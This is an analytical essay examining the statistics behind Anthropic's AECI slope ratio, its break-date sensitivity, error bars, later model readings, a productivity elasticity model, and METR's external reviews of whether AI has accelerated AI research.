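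The ratio first appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's capabilities and safety released with it in April. Until then, Anthropic had relied on a set of difficult research tasks. A model that failed them probably couldn't accelerate research much, but recent models pass nearly all of them. The ratio has a similar purpose. Anthropic reasons that if capability has not accelerated, AI has not accelerated it. If it has, the company has to look for the cause, because more staff or computing power could have the same effect.

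The ratio is secondary evidence. In each assessment, Anthropic gives most weight to the experience of its staff, who use the models every day and don't find them close to replacing senior researchers.

### How Anthropic calculates it

The Anthropic ECI (AECI) is the company's own version of Epoch AI's index. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the capabilities of about 300 models and the difficulties of hundreds of benchmarks together. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, and most of the benchmarks are internal.
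2. Take the best configuration of each Claude model, and drop every model that does not beat all earlier ones.
3. Fit two straight lines to the remaining scores, with the break at one of the three models before the newest. Repeat this for each of the three.
4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one.

Few benchmarks and models link the internal data to the public data, so AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. Nobody outside Anthropic can recalculate the AECI scores, because most of the benchmarks are secret.

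Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models to see how much the ratio moved. It also ran a walk-forward check, which re-estimates the whole index at each past release date using only the data available then. If every new model had looked like a break when it came out, the apparent break at Mythos Preview would mean little. This check guards well against a fit's tendency to overrate the newest models. But the record contains only eight frontier models before Mythos Preview, and the first three are needed to fit the initial line, which leaves five past cases. Even if Mythos Preview stood out more than all five, the p-value could not fall below one in six.

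The error bars come from 100 refits, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two refits share most of their benchmarks, so their results are similar. For a simple average, the spread across such refits is half the standard error that a fresh set of benchmarks would produce. Anthropic describes no correction for this, so the correct intervals may be about twice as wide as the published ones.

### What a range from 1.86 to 4.3 means

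Anthropic reported a slope ratio between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the break date. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the break is at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it is at Claude Opus 4.6, less than three months later.

The earlier slope hardly changes, so almost all of the spread in the ratio comes from the later slope. Mythos Preview came out about four and a half months after Opus 4.5 and two months after Opus 4.6. Multiplying each later slope by its period gives a rise of about 11 points in both cases, so the two ratios differ mainly because the same rise is divided by different lengths of time.

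Moving the break forward to Opus 4.6 more than doubled the later slope, which means nearly all of the extra growth came with the last model. If growth had already been faster since Opus 4.5, the later slope would have stayed about the same. A slope over two months is also very sensitive to errors. The published interval for Mythos Preview implies a standard error of 1.7 points, and an error of that size changes the slope by about 10 points a year.

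None of the three ratios has a confidence interval or a significance test. Their range includes 2, the value relevant to the threshold, but it reflects only the choice of three break dates. Including sampling error would widen the range.

### One model above the line

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview, gives figures for a simple test. A line through the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of growth, while Opus 4.7 is only 1.0 point above.

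Chow's predictive test asks whether a new point is too far from the old line to be noise. If the eight models are evenly spaced and the new one follows after the same interval, the standard error of the prediction is

s·√(1 + 1/8 + 4.5²/42) = 1.27·s,

where s is the typical scatter of the models around the line. The 1 represents the new model's own scatter, and the other two terms represent the uncertainty of the line. With six degrees of freedom, the 5% cut-off is 2.45 standard errors, or 3.1·s. A gap of 5.8 points is therefore significant only if s is below about 1.9 points.

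This test assumes that Mythos Preview's score is as precise as the earlier ones. It is probably less precise, because Anthropic found that most benchmarks in the index are too easy for the model. If the earlier models scatter by 1 point and Mythos Preview has an additional error of 1.7 points, the gap is 2.7 standard errors. If the additional error is twice as large, as the argument about overlapping refits suggests, the gap is only 1.6 standard errors. Mythos Preview was probably above the old trend, but the evidence is weaker than it looks on the chart.

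Even a precise score would not show that the growth rate had changed. Capability could have jumped by 5.8 points and then continued to grow by 13.6 points a year, or growth could have risen to about 48 points a year after Opus 4.6. Both explanations fit the score exactly, so only scores from later models can distinguish them.

### The readings after Mythos Preview

The later cards give these AECI scores:

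| Model | Card | Score | 95% interval | Position according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Mythos 5, June | 158.9 | 156.2 to 162.8 | above the old line |
| Mythos 5 | Mythos 5, June | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 | above it by a similar amount |
| Opus 5 | Opus 5, July | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | above it |
| Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5.1, September | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 | above it by a similar amount |

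Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as both above the trend line and still on the established trend, which may explain why accounts of the result differ. The model is above the line fitted before Mythos Preview, but the rise from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 is about what that line's slope predicts.

In the nine weeks between those two models, the score would have risen 2.3 points at the old growth rate, 4.7 at double that rate, and more than 8 at a rate of 48 points a year. It actually rose 2.4. That makes the steepest rate very unlikely but doesn't rule out a doubled rate, because the gap between 2.4 and 4.7 is only about as large as the error in a single score.

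Scores from different cards should not be joined into one series, because Anthropic re-estimates all the scores for each card. Read as one series, the table shows no progress from Opus 5 to Mythos 5.1. In its September card, however, Anthropic lowered Opus 5 to 160.7 and Mythos 5 to 159.5 after adding benchmark results for both, and in that card Mythos 5.1 is 1.3 points above Opus 5. Anthropic notes that these revisions are well within the error bars. Still, both scores fell after the results were added, as one would expect if a new model's first score tends to be too high.

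In the September edition, Mythos 5.1 scores 2.5 points above Mythos 5, which came out twelve weeks earlier. Over that time, the old growth rate would produce a gain of 3.1 points, and a doubled rate would produce 6.3. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so this comparison cannot rule out a doubling either.

Anthropic concludes from these readings that Mythos Preview raised the trend line once, with no lasting effect on the growth rate. The point estimates support this, but four models in five months are not enough to be sure. With an error of 2 points per model, the slope through them has a standard error of 6.7 points a year. A test would have only about an even chance of detecting a doubling of the slope from 13.6 to 27.2 points a year. A fifth model after another six or seven weeks would raise that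 chance to about 80%, if the errors are independent.

### Models that do not count

The ratio includes only models that set a record. After a jump, this rule excludes models that would show whether the faster growth was general. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were both on the pre-jump trend line, but they didn't change the ratio because neither beat Mythos Preview.

If the later line starts from the old trend at the date of Opus 4.6, the slope ratio is roughly 3.6 with Mythos Preview as the only later model. Adding Opus 4.7 would reduce it to about 2.3.

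The rule was also hard to apply to Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports a score that is nominally the highest the company had measured, but statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as a non-frontier model and left the ratio unchanged. In the September card, however, Anthropic calls Opus 5 the previous frontier.

The omission does not seem to have favored the company. In the same rough calculation, without Opus 4.7, the ratio falls from 3.6 to 2.5 when Mythos 5 is added, and to 2.1 when Opus 5 is also added. A single jump produces this steady fall because the same extra points are spread over a longer period. After a real change in slope, the ratio would have stayed about the same. An updated ratio in each card would therefore have been useful evidence, but Anthropic gave none for Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1.

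One simple explanation for the jump is model size. The blogger thezvi argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Mythos Preview is above the trend because it can use its extra size, and notes that Anthropic probably also evaluated it after a longer delay than other models. On this reading, the frontier series switched to a larger class of model in April. A series of Opus models alone would show no departure from the trend until Opus 5 in July. But size doesn't obviously explain why Opus 5 matched Mythos 5, unless Opus 5 is also larger than its predecessors.

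### From a bend to its cause

A break test can show that growth changed, but not why. Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that the bend at Mythos Preview was not a doubling caused by AI.

Anthropic's most direct evidence is that human researchers made the advances behind the gains. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the AI models of the time had given them no significant help. The later scores also fit this explanation, since a few specific advances would produce a jump rather than lasting faster growth. But the company acknowledges that its evidence about the advances is the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details are commercially sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information but has not published how much of the 5.8 points the advances explain. The interviews also can't establish how long the work would have taken without AI writing code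 and running experiments around it.

Anthropic also argues that any acceleration that went into Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the bend is not evidence of what Mythos Preview itself can do for research. This is correct, but it does not show that AI had no part in the bend. If earlier models had already doubled the pace, the company would have crossed its threshold without noticing. The argument also makes later scores less reassuring. Anthropic staff had used Mythos Preview widely for less than two months when Opus 4.7 came out, so Opus 4.7's ordinary score is little evidence about Mythos Preview's effect on research.

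Only the productivity argument includes numbers. Technical staff estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic calculated that this less than doubles the speed of overall progress, partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the speed would require roughly ten times the reported uplift.

Anthropic did not publish the elasticity behind this estimate, which measures how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. A simple version of the calculation is

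progress multiplier = (output multiplier)^e,

where e is the elasticity. A doubling at 40 times the output implies that e is about 0.19. Other values give very different results:

| Elasticity | Progress with 4 times the output | Output needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 1.3 times as fast | 40 times |
| 0.3 | 1.5 times as fast | 10 times |
| 0.4 | 1.7 times as fast | 5.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times as fast | 4 times |

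The claim that progress had not doubled holds for any elasticity below 0.5, but a doubling is still far away only if the elasticity is low. At 0.4, a further rise of less than 50% in staff output would be enough to reach it.

The reported fourfold uplift is also doubtful. It comes from an informal, opt-in poll with 130 responses, according to Anthropic's Opus 4.7 card. METR, in an assessment that Anthropic printed in the Mythos 5.1 card, suspects the self-reports were too high. If so, the multiplier is lower at every elasticity, which supports Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos Preview.

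Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows that the number of lines of code merged per engineer each day was constant until 2024, began to climb in 2025 and rose more steeply in 2026. Yet the AECI frontier followed a nearly straight line through February 2026. Either more code adds little to capability or its effect takes longer to appear.

Anthropic followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, and in some cases the model had carried out a plan specified by a person. This is useful evidence that AI has not sped up research through a few spectacular discoveries, but much weaker evidence that it has not done so through many small contributions, which could add up to a large acceleration. Anthropic also notes that it mainly investigated positive claims, so it would not have found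 contributions that nobody had noticed.

### The missing comparison

All four arguments concern a growth rate that went up. AI could also have a large effect while the growth rate stays the same. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic repeats a finding from its August 2026 risk report that internal use of AI has been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress. This suggests that growth would have slowed without AI, perhaps because new ideas get harder to find.

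Suppose growth would have fallen from 13.6 to 6.8 points a year without AI but stayed at 13.6 with it. Growth would then be twice what it would have been without AI, but the slope ratio would be 1. A ratio near 1 can therefore rule out an acceleration compared with the past, but not a large contribution from AI. Estimating that contribution requires a comparison with research done without AI, for example by randomly assigning similar projects to teams with and without access to the newest model.

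The ratio also cannot reliably rule out a recent change. If the earlier models scatter by 1.5 points, a new model must be about 4.7 points above the line to be statistically significant. If the growth rate doubled, scores would take four months to rise that far above the line, and the test would then detect the change only half the time. Anthropic acknowledges in the same card that its indicators lag and that it would have difficulty measuring a very recent acceleration.

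### What outside reviewers found

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which predates the ratio, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding on automated research. METR criticized the staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. It also objected that the argument overlooked that research could accelerate substantially before AI can do all of it. This objection also matters for the later cards because they still give most weight to whether a model could replace senior researchers.

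METR had seen a nonpublic supplement that included some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

METR's tests of later models were more favorable to Anthropic's conclusion. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and called the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, in findings printed in Anthropic's June card. But the tasks were not hard enough to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. For Mythos 5.1, METR found above-trend performance on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun and below-expert performance on tasks that require more judgment. It considered both models unlikely to reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

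The published series may also leave out the most important models. In August, Axios reported that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Since the September card names Opus 5 as the previous frontier, its AECI series evidently excludes this model.

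The released models look like a jump followed by growth at the old rate, but adding Anthropic's unreleased internal models could show a lasting change in slope if they are far enough above the line. To test this, Anthropic would have to publish the internal models' completion dates and scores, with the scores re-estimated together in one edition of the index.
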